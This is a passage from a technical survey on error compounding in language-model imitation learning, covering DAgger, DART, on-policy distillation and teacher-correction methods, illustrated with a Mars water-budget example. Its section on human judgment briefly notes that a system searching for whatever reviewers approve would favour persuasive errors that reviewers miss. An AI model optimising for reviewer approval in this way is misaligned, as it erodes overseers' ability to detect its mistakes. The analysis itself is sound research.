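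The experiments offer some support for both explanations. In the running-sum task, larger models handled long records better but were no better at ignoring errors in them. We would expect this if self-conditioning came from good prediction, because a better predictor picks up clues about the author at least as well as a weaker one. Sinha and colleagues similarly suggest that the ability to learn a task from a few examples in the input may also lead models to pick up a pattern of mistakes. The copying in *Pigeonholing* also makes sense as prediction, since a person who has given the same answer five times will probably give it a sixth time.

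Serval's irrelevant text, however, contained no errors that could suggest a careless author, and the model still lost count. That looks more like difficulty with an unusual context than imitation of a careless author. In most experiments the two explanations are hard to tell apart, because a record full of wrong totals is both unusual and a sign of carelessness.

One way to test whether a model is predicting a careless author would be to announce that a different, careful person takes over at the next step. If accuracy returned, the model had been predicting a careless author. *Pigeonholing* reports a partial version of this test, in which the same claims appeared either as the model's earlier replies or as the user's opinion. On controversial questions, Nam and colleagues found that models reversed their position in 28% of responses when the opposite view appeared as their own earlier reply,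 and in 18% when it came from the user. In the geometry problems, however, a user's wrong suggestion did slightly more harm than mistakes presented as the model's own.

The two explanations imply different remedies. If the model lacks experience with flawed chains, more human examples of them would help. If it is predicting what a careless author would write, more examples of careless authors making further mistakes could lead it to make more mistakes too. Examples in which someone notices the error and corrects it would help in both cases.

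### Mistaking a guess for knowledge

An imitator can also draw the wrong conclusion from a step of its own that looks competent. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega et al., 2021) calls this error an auto-suggestive delusion. People often write something down because they know it, so a model trained on their text learns that what they write is reliable. It then treats its own guesses as equally reliable.

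Suppose that people on Mars read the gauge on a water tank, write "the tank is full" or "the tank is empty", and act accordingly. Half the tanks are full. A model learns from their notes but can't see the gauge. In the notes, a tank described as full really is full, so the model learns that

P(full | a person wrote "full") = 1.

When the model has to write the note itself, it picks "full" half the time, at random. Its choice doesn't affect the tank, so the chance that the tank is full remains one half. But the model continues the text as if it had read the gauge. In the notation of causal inference, where do(…) marks something that one has brought about rather than observed,

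P(full | do(write "full")) = ½.

New evidence can make the mistake worse. Suppose 2% of pipes are blocked, and the model guesses "full" for a tank nobody has checked. Someone opens the tap, but no water comes out. A person who had read the gauge and written "full" would rightly conclude that the pipe was blocked, and the model has learned to write the same thing. But for an unchecked tank, the chance that it is empty is 0.5, while the chance that it is full with a blocked pipe is 0.5 × 0.02, or 0.01. The tank is therefore empty in about 98% of such cases, yet someone is sent to repair the pipe because the model treated its guess as a reading.

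The text can look ordinary, since people do write "full", find no water and look for a blockage. The state is strange only because of how it came about, which the text doesn't record, so a test that measures how unusual a text is could miss it entirely. The delusion also differs from predicting a careless author, where a slip makes the later steps worse, because in the delusion a guess makes the later steps too confident.

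The delusion requires a hidden factor that affected what the human wrote and also matters for what comes next. Ortega and colleagues note that without such a factor, a model can treat its own actions as evidence without harm, and that the problem may have little effect in many practical domains. If the question and the earlier steps contain everything the human relied on, a perfect imitator has the same grounds for each step as the human.

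The problem also doesn't arise for a perfect model of text that only has to produce more text. Its notes would be indistinguishable from people's, like the chains of the imitator that guessed when the supply ship would come. The model is right to treat the word "full" as evidence about the rest of the note, because the rest has to fit that word and there is no particular tank for the note to be wrong about. The problem starts when someone uses the note to decide about a real tank, or when the next line depends on what a real tap does.

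An imitator with limited abilities can have the same problem even when no fact about the world is hidden from it. Suppose a person uses a calculator and writes down a product in a single step. An imitator that copies this step without a calculator may write a wrong product, then rely on it as firmly as the person relied on the right one. A perfect imitator would get the product right, because it follows from the question, but for a weaker one the calculator plays the same role as the gauge.

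The argument doesn't establish how often current language models make this mistake. The wrong record number in Serval's ledger shows that a model may keep building on a false value in its own history, but Serval lists other explanations besides the model treating that value as known. The model may just have been adding one to the last number, as the task instructed.

To prevent the delusion, Ortega and colleagues propose that a model should treat its own actions as interventions, so that it learns about the world only from what happens afterwards. It would then write "full", see no water and conclude that the tank is probably empty. A model can't learn this from notes written by people who could read the gauge, because in those notes the word always matches the state of the tank. They propose instead training the model's actions on what an expert would have done in the same situation, whatever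 the model did. For the tank, someone who can see the gauge would read a history that the model wrote and say what they would write next.

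## Asking a human at the states the imitator reaches

To learn how an expert would continue a history that a model wrote, someone has to show experts such histories. Ross and colleagues built a training procedure called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) around this idea. It starts with behaviour cloning, then keeps adding examples from the states the imitator reaches as the imitator changes.

### The procedure

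1. The expert writes some chains, and behaviour cloning on these chains gives a first imitator.
2. The imitator writes chains of its own.
3. For each state in those chains, the expert writes the step they would take there. This step is the label.
4. The researchers add the new pairs of state and label to all the data from earlier rounds.
5. They train a new imitator on the whole collection and go back to step 2.

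After the last round, they keep whichever imitator did best in a validation test.

At step 2 the imitator always continues from its own text, not from the expert's labels, so the expert sees the states that the imitator's mistakes lead to. Training compares the imitator's prediction with the label, so a wrong step in the chain is only context and the imitator doesn't learn to copy it.

Early imitators make many mistakes and can reach states that later ones never visit. DAgger therefore has an optional setting, β, which is the probability that the expert rather than the imitator chooses each step while the chains are being collected. In the version above, β is 1 in the first round and 0 afterwards.

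DAgger had three forerunners. Forward training trains a separate model for each step on the states that the models for earlier steps reach, so it is impractical for long chains. SEARN and SMILe choose at random among models from successive rounds, and some of those models are worse than others.

### Two rounds on the water budget

Suppose the imitator that left out "per person" in the water budget for Mars was trained by behaviour cloning. The researchers show its chain of reasoning to an engineer and ask what the next step should be in each state it reached.

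| Step | The imitator's step | The engineer's label |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The next supply ship comes after 500 days. | The same. |
| 3 | Drinking, cooking and washing take 25 litres per day. | Drinking, cooking and washing take 25 litres per person per day. |
| 4 | Recycling recovers 80%, so the loss is 5 litres per day. | Correction: the 25 litres are for one person, not for all 40. |
| 5 | Over 500 days that makes 2,500 litres. | Correction: both daily figures are for one person, not for all 40. |
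| 10 | Decision: ship all the water from Earth and send no ice plant. | Correction: this budget covers one person. Work it out again for 40. |

Steps 6 to 9 get similar corrections, so this one chain provides seven examples of someone responding to the slip. At the rate we assumed earlier, a thousand human chains would contain only about one such state.

The new imitator trains on the original human chains, these ten labels and labels for many other chains. In the second round it makes the slip less often. When it still makes the slip, it may write the recycling loss at step 4 as before, and then at step 5 write, "Correction: the need is 25 litres per person per day." At step 6 it uses the uncorrected loss from step 4 and writes that 500 days make 2,500 litres. The engineer's label for step 6 is, "The loss is then 5 litres per person per day, or 200 litres for all 40."

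The first imitator never corrected anything, so its chains couldn't contain a half-finished correction. The procedure repeats because each new imitator makes some mistakes that the previous one didn't. It also keeps the old data, because an imitator trained only on the latest labels might forget how to continue a sound chain.

### No-regret learning

The guarantee for DAgger comes from the theory of online learning, which studies a learner that repeatedly makes a choice and then finds out how bad it was. The learner's regret is its average loss over N rounds minus the average loss of the best single choice in hindsight. In a no-regret method, the regret falls to zero as N grows, whatever the losses are. The learner may still do badly if even the best single choice was bad.

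In DAgger, the choice in each round is an imitator, and its loss is its average disagreement with the expert in the states it reaches. Suppose four successive imitators disagree with the expert in 30%, 12%, 6% and 4% of their own states, an average of 13%, and one fixed imitator would have disagreed in only 5% of all those states. The regret is then 8 percentage points. At least one of the four must do no worse than their average, so its error in its own states is at most 5% + 8% = 13%.

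The same reasoning works for any number of rounds. Let εₙ be the average loss of the best fixed imitator on the states from all N rounds. Then some imitator in the sequence has an average loss on its own states of at most εₙ plus the regret. Theorem 3.1 of Ross and colleagues states that if N is roughly proportional to T, apart from logarithmic factors, this loss is at most

εₙ + O(1/T),

where O(1/T) is a term that shrinks at least as fast as 1/T.

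The theorem assumes that each round has unlimited chains and that β falls at least exponentially from round to round. It also assumes that the loss is bounded and strongly convex, meaning that a graph of the loss against the imitator's parameters is a bowl with some minimum curvature. Each new round of data then moves the bottom of the bowl only slightly, so the imitator changes less and less between rounds. With a fixed number of chains per round, the proof requires about T² rounds, though the researchers think a finer analysis might bring this close to T. A neural network's loss is not a convex function of its parameters, so the theorem suggests that DAgger should work for language models but does not guarantee it.

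Recoverability enters in Theorem 3.2 through u, the most that one wrong step can cost if the expert takes over afterwards. Putting Theorem 3.1's limit in place of the error rate ε′ in the earlier bound, uTε′, gives

imitator's cost ≤ expert's cost + uTεₙ + O(1),

after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT. This requires a loss that is never smaller than the rate of disagreement with the expert. The O(1) is a constant that doesn't grow with T. When only the final decision counts, the total cost can't exceed 1, so even a constant could make the bound useless. More rounds make it smaller.

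In the button game, the cloned player pressed the wrong button in 28.7% of 100 rounds, although its error rate on the expert's states was 1%. Suppose a player who can see all the earlier pictures learns from DAgger's labels until εₙ is 1%. Since u is 1 in this game, the bound for 100 rounds is one mistake plus the constant. Labels can't help as much if the player sees only the current picture and the last button pressed, because a state after a slip looks exactly like a state after a correct press but requires the opposite button.

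### Karts, Mario and handwriting

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two games and a reading task. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, a human expert gave the correct steering for each image, and a simple linear controller learned to steer around a track floating in space. Each lap supplied about 1,000 labels. With behaviour cloning, more data didn't reduce the number of falls per lap, because the expert's laps were all alike and contained few recoveries. The controller trained with SMILe still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. The one trained with DAgger almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15.

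In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. Behaviour cloning again stopped improving with more data. The planner always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so the learner had no example of what to do when Mario was pressed up against one, and he often got stuck there. A learner trained with DAgger reached such positions in its own runs and learned to get out of them. It travelled an average distance of about 2,980 on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 long. When the planner kept making some of the moves in later rounds, with β halving each round, the average was 3,030, perhaps because the runs then contained fewer repeated images of Mario stuck in one place.

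The handwriting task used about 6,600 words. The model read each word one letter at a time, using an image of the letter and its own guess for the previous letter. A version that ignored the previous letter got 82% of letters right. Training with the correct previous letter, as in teacher forcing, raised this to 83.6%, and DAgger raised it to 85.5%. With some settings, SEARN did about as well as DAgger.

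Of the three experiments, the handwriting task is the closest to text generation, since the model's outputs become its inputs, but it showed the smallest gain. Only one input came from an earlier output, so errors had less room to build up. The task also needed no new labels, because the third letter of a word is the same whatever the model guessed for the second. But the right next step in a reasoning chain depends on what the imitator has already written, so someone has to read the chain to supply it. Only the kart game used a human expert, and steering a kart takes little thought.

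### When agreement with the expert is the wrong target

DAgger counts every disagreement with the expert equally, though some matter far more than others. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) gives the example of a car learning to drive beside a cliff. After the car goes over the edge, the expert's label is always to go straight, which is very easy to imitate. A learner that drives off immediately disagrees with the expert only once, while one that stays on the road may disagree many times. DAgger could therefore select the learner that drives off the cliff.

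Something similar could happen in written reasoning. Suppose an imitator ends its water budget at step 3 with "Decision: this needs further study." If the labeller treats the chain as finished and writes nothing more, that imitator disagrees with the labeller once, while an imitator that attempts all ten steps and gets two slightly wrong disagrees twice.

In Ross and Bagnell's variant, AggreVaTe, the imitator runs up to a random point and tries some step there. The expert then finishes the task, and the researchers record the total cost from that point. The imitator trains to choose steps after which the expert can finish at low cost, so a step over the cliff counts as very bad. Their bound on the extra cost has no separate factor u, because the loss already includes the later consequences of each step.

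This variant needs a way to score the outcome of an unprecedented decision, which people who want to imitate human reasoning usually lack. It can also mislead an imitator that is much less capable than the expert. Ross and Bagnell describe an expert who can safely take a short, narrow road between two cliffs. Even if the imitator could never learn to drive that road, the recorded costs will lead it there, because the expert always got through. Similarly, an expert who can reliably multiply large numbers would make a chain of reasoning that depends on mental arithmetic look safe for a model that can't do the arithmetic.

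DAgger can also get stuck when the model is too simple. In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) construct a case in which a robot makes three moves down a branching path and can only learn "always left" or "always right". The expert goes left at the top, then labels every later move "left" on the left-hand branch and "right" on the right-hand branch. "Always left" is the better rule because it disagrees with the expert only when the robot lands on the right-hand branch by chance.

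If by chance most of the first demonstrations land on the right branch, the robot starts with "always right". The expert then labels every run left, right, right. Most of the labels are "right", so retraining never changes the rule. Behaviour cloning would settle on "always left" as the expert's demonstrations accumulated. The probability of getting stuck can fall exponentially with the number of initial demonstrations. Getting stuck doesn't contradict Theorem 3.1, because "always right" is the best fixed rule for the states that DAgger collected, with an εₙ of one third. The theorem compares the imitator with the best one for those states, which may be the wrong states to train on.

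A more capable model could learn both branches. In 100 simulated grid worlds, Laskey and colleagues found that DAgger outperformed behaviour cloning when the model was too simple to match the expert. With large decision trees, which could match it, the two methods improved at the same rate. The gain from asking the expert again therefore depends on how far the imitator is from matching human reasoning. The expert in these tests was a program that knew the best move in every state.

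### Three ways to label a flawed chain

DAgger treats the expert as a fixed rule that gives the right step in any state, but a person handed a half-finished chain has to decide how to proceed. Suppose they read the imitator's water budget up to step 5, which gives a loss of 2,500 litres over 500 days. They could continue it as written, correct it, or start again.

If the person continues from the slip, the label is "The settlement needs 2,500 litres." The imitator would have written this anyway, so it learns nothing about the slip. Its measured disagreement with people would be low, and the researchers might conclude that training had worked. But if the people who take over never repair a slip, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is again quadratic in T.

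From the label "Correction: these figures are for one person", the imitator learns to notice a conflict between two lines and repair it, as the person would want a colleague to do. The correction takes only a step or two, so u stays small. An imitator trained on many flawed chains may start "correcting" sound ones, so the data should also include plenty of sound chains.

A label that discards the chain is useful when the reader can tell that something has gone wrong but can't find it. It doesn't show the imitator what the error was, so the next attempt may repeat it. This hardly matters if the imitator makes the error in only one attempt in twenty and always recognises the result as bad, because an attempt and its retry will both contain the error only once in 400 times.

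The instruction to write "what a human would do here" doesn't settle which of these labels is right. Suppose 80% of people are attentive and correct a slip at each later step with probability 0.95, while the other 20% do so with probability 0.1. Both groups make the slip equally often. A person new to the chain will correct it with probability 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 78%. But if a slip in a human's own chain has already survived three more steps, the person writing it is almost certainly inattentive, because an attentive person would nearly always have corrected it by then. The probability that this person corrects it at the next step is only about 10%.

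"What a human would do here" can therefore mean what the author of this text would write next, or what a new reader would write next. Behaviour cloning learns the author's continuation from human chains. DAgger can collect the new reader's continuation, but only if the instructions allow readers to question the text they are given. For a chain that ends in a decision, the best instruction is probably to write what a competent person would write next if they were responsible for the outcome and someone else had written the chain so far.

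Asking new readers also weakens the imitator's tendency to infer a careless author from earlier errors. In DAgger's data, the imitator wrote the earlier steps and someone else wrote the label, so three mistakes in a row are no evidence of how careful the labeller is. But the collection still includes the original human chains, where the earlier steps are evidence of how careful the author is.

The imitator can benefit even if readers disagree. Suppose half of them would continue the flawed budget and half would correct it, independently at each state. An imitator that learned these proportions would have a 50% chance of correcting the slip at each of the seven later steps. It would miss all seven chances less than 1% of the time, though a correction at step 10 may come too late to rework the budget. Disagreement does more harm if the readers' choices share a cause, such as an error that is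 hard to see.

### How well people label states they did not create

Laskey and colleagues compared DAgger with behaviour cloning using human experts on a real robot. Ten students familiar with robotics taught an arm to push one object at least 10 cm away from its neighbours on a table. For behaviour cloning, each student steered the arm through 60 demonstrations with a game controller. For DAgger, each student gave the same first 20 demonstrations, then watched two rounds of 20 half-speed videos of the trained robot and used a mouse to mark what it should have done.

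The robots trained by behaviour cloning succeeded in about 60% of tests and the DAgger robots in about 40%. In DAgger the robot's mistakes had put it in a wide variety of positions, some of which required backing up or turning sharply, and these responses seem to have been harder to learn. When each robot was tested on held-out examples from its own kind of data, the average movement error was 3.4 mm for the DAgger robot and 2.1 mm for the robot trained by behaviour cloning.

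The students' labels also differed from what they did when they were in control. Five of them steered the arm through demonstrations, then labelled their own runs with the mouse. The correlation between the two sets of commands was 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for movement in and out. The students had reached these states themselves, so unfamiliar states can't explain the mismatch. It more likely comes from labelling without seeing what each command does, or from using a mouse instead of a controller.

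That makes the study weaker evidence about written reasoning. A person who labels a chain writes a sentence, just as they would when solving the problem, and can see at once how it fits with the lines above. But other difficulties carry over. Labellers never see what would have followed from their label, because the imitator continues from its own step. They also have to reconstruct the reasoning behind a chain they didn't write. The study shows that human labels can make DAgger worse than behaviour cloning, but with ten participants and two rounds of labels, it is too small to show how often this happens.

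### Adding errors while a person works

Researchers can introduce errors while a person is doing the task, instead of asking people to label the imitator's chains. In *DART*, Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017) added random disturbances to a person's commands while that person steered a robot. The person saw the robot go off course and brought it back, so the demonstrations contained recoveries. The person stayed in control and never had to label a video afterwards.

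If the noise is well below the imitator's own error rate, the demonstrations won't cover the states the imitator reaches, but if it is too high, the person spends most of the time correcting for it. DART estimates the right amount by measuring how far a partly trained imitator departs from the expert. When actions are discrete, as written steps are, the best noise rate under DART is the proportion of steps at which the imitator and the expert disagree.

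They also bound how much the imitator's total error on its own runs can differ from its total error on the noisy demonstrations. If the loss at each step is between 0 and 1, the difference is at most

T√(½ KL(R‖E)),

where R stands for the probabilities of the robot's whole runs and E for those of the noisy demonstrations. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state and nobody adds noise, any departure by the robot has probability zero in the demonstrations, so this KL divergence is infinite. Suitable noise gives every action some probability and makes it finite. The argument assumes that the noise doesn't change how the expert behaves, which may not be true of people. Noise also brings no benefit if the robot can represent the expert perfectly and has enough data.

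Four people with experience in robotics used DART to teach a robot to clear a path to a bottle of mustard in a crowded cupboard. Each gave 10 ordinary demonstrations and then 30 more with each method. The robot succeeded 49% of the time with ordinary demonstrations and 79% with DART. Doubling the noise DART adds lowered its success rate to 72%, possibly because the task became too hard for the people. The researchers didn't try DAgger with these participants. When the expert was a program, DART matched DAgger on four simulated walking and running tasks, and on the hardest it needed a third of DAgger's computing time.

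Random errors would probably work less well in text. Swapping words at random in the water budget would produce obvious nonsense, while the imitator's actual mistake was to leave out "per person". A closer equivalent would have a person write the budget while a program occasionally replaced one of their steps with the imitator's version. If the program replaced step 3, the person would see the missing words and write a correction at step 4. They would already know the problem, so they would have much less to read than with DAgger. But the chain would contain only single errors that are soon corrected, not the states an imitator reaches after building on its own errors for fifty steps.

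### Human judgment in unfamiliar states

All these methods assume that people know what to do in the states they are shown. That is reasonable when the mistake is a unit error, but people also learned their judgment from a limited range of experience. Their intuitions about risk, fairness or what is worth wanting may be sensible in ordinary circumstances and almost arbitrary elsewhere. If an imitator reaches a state that no human's reasoning has reached, a human label there may be as unreliable as the imitator's own step.

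Suppose that after several hundred steps, a chain of reasoning about the Mars settlement concludes that the first crew should accept a one-in-five chance of dying because millions of later settlers will benefit. Each step seemed plausible to the people who read it. Some readers will accept the conclusion because they can't find a flaw in the argument, and others will reject it because it feels wrong. Neither reaction shows that the reader can judge such a question. An argument can be extremely persuasive and still be wrong, and a long search through possible arguments can easily turn up one like that.

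People have some protection against this. They can reason slowly about cases where their intuitions fail, and careful reasoning has often worked well in circumstances far from those in which people learned to reason. They can also recheck an argument when they have a strong feeling that something is wrong. But intuition and reasoning sometimes lead to the same mistake, particularly when a person wants the conclusion to be true. Sometimes a person is so confident in one that they ignore the other.

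One reply is that a reviewer only has to recognise a bad state, which is often easier than finding the right way forward from it. An engineer who can't follow a 300-step argument about future generations may still see that it started from a wrong population figure, or that it has drifted from the question about water. The reviewer can then use the label to send the imitator back to the last state they understood. A reviewer who is merely confused can say so.

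This works best when the imitator's own errors made the state unfamiliar, because it can return to an earlier, familiar one. It is less useful when the question itself leads to unfamiliar states. For example, to reason soundly about a first settlement on another planet, the imitator may always have to decide how much risk to accept for people not yet born. If reviewers reject all such states, the imitator will never reach a decision, but if they let some through, they are relying on the judgment that was in doubt.

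Reviewers can also fail to recognize an error, and training on their corrections leaves behind the errors they miss. Suppose an imitator makes a serious error in 10 chains out of 100, and reviewers notice it in 8 of them. DAgger provides corrections for those 8. If the imitator learns them perfectly, 2 chains out of 100 still contain a serious error, both of a kind that reviewers miss. The measured disagreement is now zero, and the same reviewers would find nothing if they checked the chains again. Reviewers with different knowledge, or a way to check the facts, might find some of the remaining errors, such as the false date for the supply ship.

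An imitator that only makes accidental slips is less dangerous here than a system that searches for whatever reviewers will approve, because such a search favours persuasive errors. Accidental slips are no more persuasive than other text. DAgger creates less pressure towards persuasive errors because it trains the imitator to reproduce the reviewer's own step, not to win approval for its steps. Some of that pressure returns if the researchers generate many chains and keep those that reviewers like best.

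### The cost of reading long chains

In the kart game, the controller steered five times a second, so the 1,000 labels for a lap covered little more than three minutes of driving, and fifteen laps of labels cover less than an hour. A step of reasoning takes longer to judge. If DAgger needs a number of chains roughly proportional to their length, as in the more hopeful estimate, then 1,000-step chains need on the order of a million labels (1,000 chains of 1,000 steps each). At a minute per label, that is about eight years of full-time work for one person. If DAgger needs T² chains, as in the proof for limited data, the work is a thousand times greater. These estimates ignore constants, and the experiments used far fewer rounds than the theory would suggest, but the labour clearly grows faster than the length of the chains.

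Much of that work would be repetitive. In the water budget, seven of the ten labels were nearly the same correction. The researchers could instead ask for one label per chain at a random point, which would give more varied examples. But the reviewer would have to read everything before that point to write a single label, an average of about 500 steps in a chain of 1,000. Someone who labels the whole chain in order reads only one new step per label. As a compromise, the reviewer could read until the first serious error, label a few of the states that follow, and move on to another chain.

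Reviewers could also read short excerpts, which would save time and limit them to material they understand, but an excerpt can leave out information they need. In steps 6 to 8 of the water budget, the total, the reserve and the weight follow correctly from each other, but the number of settlers is in step 1 and the missing words are in step 3. A summary of the earlier steps would help only if it mentioned both, and its writer would have to read the whole chain and notice that they mattered.

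## Training on the imitator's own chains without a human

When human corrections cost too much, developers can use other methods to prepare an imitator for the states it reaches by itself. A stronger model can label the imitator's steps, the training text can include errors and their corrections, or a program can reward chains that end in the right answer. These methods are cheaper, but they rely less on human reasoning, to varying degrees.

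### A stronger model as the expert

In on-policy distillation, a small language model (the student) generates a chain, and a larger one (the teacher) computes next-token probabilities at every point in that chain. The student then trains to match those probabilities. In *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) treated the teacher as an expert that the student can query in any state, much as a person serves as the expert in DAgger. The teacher gives a probability for each token in the vocabulary, whereas a human labeller would write a single continuation.

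With probability λ, their algorithm trains the student on chains that the student has just written, and otherwise on chains from a fixed collection. Setting λ to 0 gives behaviour cloning with the teacher's probabilities as labels, while setting it to 1 trains the student only on states it reaches itself. The students could already write passable text before this training. They had between 77 and 800 million parameters, and the teacher had about 3 billion. On summarisation, training on their own text improved the students 2.1 times as much as the usual forms of distillation did. The ratio was 1.7 on translation and 1.9 on arithmetic problems.

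*Pass the Baton* (2026) describes the method as standard in post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on a large body of text. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, also describe variants that need no stronger model. In one, a copy of the student sees the worked solution, and the copy's probabilities serve as the labels.

For anyone who wants to imitate people, the teacher is only a stand-in. If d is the total variation distance between whole chains, then

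d(student, people) ≤ d(student, teacher) + d(teacher, people).

Suppose the student is 0.02 from the teacher and the teacher is 0.15 from people. The student is then between 0.13 and 0.17 from people, and further distillation can reduce only the 0.02 between student and teacher. A teacher that learned from human text by teacher forcing also has exposure bias.

### An expert that takes over

An agent's steps change the environment it works in. A programming agent, for example, opens files, edits them and runs tests, sometimes for dozens of turns. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how far such agents strayed from the expert they had learned to copy. They converted each history into a vector representing its content and compared the agents' vectors with the expert's at each turn. The gap dipped slightly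 until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept rising more slowly. Separate groups of the expert's own runs stayed close to each other.

Lauffer points out in *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections* that a student can reach states the expert never visits by taking a different approach to the problem, even if it makes no mistakes.

In their remedy, the student starts a task, and the expert takes over at a random turn among the first 30 and finishes it. The researchers keep the chain only if the resulting code passes its tests. The student then trains on the expert's turns, with its own turns as context. DAgger would ask the expert for one step in each state, which wouldn't show whether the expert's approach worked. The new method gives the student a complete recovery to learn from, but the expert determines which states come after the handover,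 so DAgger's guarantee is not known to apply.

Before this training, a student with 32 billion parameters solved 31.2% of the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified. It solved 34.4% after ordinary imitation, which used 2,000 of the expert's chains, and 39.0% after training on 961 of the corrected chains and 961 written entirely by the expert. The relative improvement over ordinary imitation was 13% for this student and 14% for one with 7 billion parameters. When the larger student also trained on its own turns, it solved 31.8%, losing nearly all the benefit.

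The expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, received the student's turns without any sign that another model had written them. It could have inferred that the author was careless and continued carelessly, but it fixed 62.3% of the bugs in the main set of training problems. The filter removed the other attempts, so the student trained only on states from which the expert had recovered.

### When the teacher struggles too

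A teacher that guides a student through the student's own chain has to continue from text the teacher would not have written. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking When It Strays*, argue that the teacher's advice is poor in these states, a problem they call reversed exposure bias. They also argue that training on the teacher's chains instead leaves the student unprepared for the states its own steps lead to.

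They looked for both problems with two teachers, Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-120b, and a student with 4 billion parameters. They compared each model's next-token probabilities after text the student had written with its probabilities after text the teacher had written. For both the student and the teacher, these probabilities diverged more as the text got longer. The teacher also consistently gave the student's tokens lower probabilities than the student did. They concluded that the teacher's feedback mostly suppresses what the student writes without offering positive guidance.

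These measurements are weaker evidence than they seem. Two solutions to the same problem soon reach different points, so the next word will differ even if both are sound. The teacher's lower probabilities are also nearly guaranteed mathematically. If the student draws its tokens from its own probabilities m and the teacher's are g, the average of log m − log g is the divergence KL(m‖g), which is never negative. Even a perfect teacher would therefore give the student's tokens lower log probabilities on average than the student does, unless the two were identical.

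In *Meet Students Where They Are*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the teacher's guidance more directly by having the teacher finish the student's solutions. The results on five sets of competition mathematics problems were as follows.

| Share of the solution already written by the student | Qwen3-4B as teacher | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as teacher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% correct | 46.6% correct |
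| Half | 28.9% | 37.1% |
| Nine tenths | 22.4% | 36.5% |

The teachers were not also tested on continuing their own half-finished solutions, so some of the decline could come from longer contexts or harder continuations. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) separates the student's successful chains from its failed ones and reports that, on failed chains, the teacher is markedly less accurate the later it takes over. The method therefore trains on the whole chain when the student succeeds but only on the opening when it fails.

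According to *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026), the teacher's probabilities in a failed chain can also have two peaks, one for continuing the error to stay consistent and one for turning back towards a sound solution. Human labellers with vague instructions face the same choice. If the student is stuck repeating itself, the teacher may predict the repetition too, which leaves the student nothing to learn.

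A student can move closer to its teacher in the states it reaches and still lose accuracy. In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a student on 904 mathematics problems that it often or always failed. Its divergence from the teacher fell during training, but its accuracy on separate test problems didn't improve, and accuracy fell in all eight training configurations they counted. In an easier setting, where failures didn't dominate the training, the same procedure raised another student's accuracy from 43.6% to 48.2%.

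The researchers calculate that eight declines out of eight would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. They treat the configurations as independent, but most were tested on the same 30 problems. The untrained student scored 46.7%, 40.0% and 40.0% in three measurements on those problems, and a baseline that was high by chance would make every later result look like a decline. The study is still a useful warning, because the falling divergence was not evidence that the student had learned to correct its errors.

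### Monitoring, backtracking and stitching

Wang and colleagues use a three-stage method to try to keep the teacher out of badly flawed states while still exposing the student to them.

1. **Monitoring.** The student writes a chain, and the teacher scores each step by the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives to the step's tokens. A step is acceptable if its score is above a boundary, which is lower when the teacher is unsure what should come next.
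2. **Backtracking.** When a step falls below the boundary, the method looks back for the step where the score dropped most sharply. The teacher continues from just before that step, so it never has to work from the error.
3. **Stitching.** The training text contains the student's chain up to the unacceptable step, then a word such as "However", then the teacher's continuation from the earlier point.

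Suppose the student's five steps score 0.85, 0.80, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.20, and the boundary is 0.30. The fifth score falls below the boundary and triggers the search, which finds the largest drop at the third step, so the teacher starts again after step 2. The student then trains on its own five steps followed by "However" and the teacher's new step 3, which teaches it to turn back from a state it reached itself.

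With the 4-billion-parameter student, average scores on three mathematics tests were:

| Training method | Qwen3-32B as teacher | gpt-oss-120b as teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's solutions only | 52.8 | 68.3 |
| Teacher replaces each rejected step immediately (best setting) | 59.4 | 75.1 |
| Monitoring, backtracking and stitching | 66.6 | 77.6 |

Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of roughly 3% across their experiments. Student models trained only on mathematics also did better on tests of science and instruction-following.

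The most important comparison for Wang and colleagues' argument is with on-policy distillation, where the teacher does advise the student in flawed states. With a 1.7-billion-parameter student, their method scored 33.8% on the 2024 AIME competition problems, and the best on-policy method they tried scored 32.9%. With 30 problems and eight attempts at each, the difference is two attempts out of 240. On a larger set of problems, their method scored 79.0% and the on-policy one 79.2%. Avoiding the teacher's bias therefore brought little or no gain in accuracy, though they report that their method needs much less time and memory. All their students had at most 7 billion parameters and trained on mathematics, so the results may not carry over to larger models or to questions without a definite answer.

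The monitoring may also miss small but decisive errors. If a step has twelve tokens, and the teacher gives eleven of them a probability of 0.9 each and the twelfth 0.01, the geometric mean is still 0.62, well above the boundary that worked best in the experiments, which was never higher than 0.3. In the Mars water budget, the step that leaves out "per person" could easily pass, and so could the steps after it.

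### Learning from errors and their repairs

The stitched chains also show the student how to recover from its errors. Removing the student's flawed steps and training it only on the sound opening and the teacher's continuation lowered accuracy from 34.2% to 32.1% on the 2024 AIME problems and from 85.6% to 83.6% on the larger set. The differences are small, but they suggest that the student benefits from seeing the errors.

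Human writing contains few examples of recovery from a dead end. Someone who solves a hard problem may abandon four approaches before finding one that works, but usually publishes only the one that worked. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (Xiang, Snell and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary training text therefore leaves out the search that produced the solution. An imitator of published reasoning learns more about how people present their conclusions than about how they reach them. Shen and colleagues propose giving extra weight in training to the tokens that bring a chain back on course, but this only helps if the data contains such tokens.

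Ye (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, deliberately added wrong steps, each followed immediately by its correction, to some of the solutions in a training set of artificial school mathematics problems. Models trained on this data reasoned more accurately than models trained on the same amount of error-free text. They wrote each solution in one pass, without being prompted to check it.

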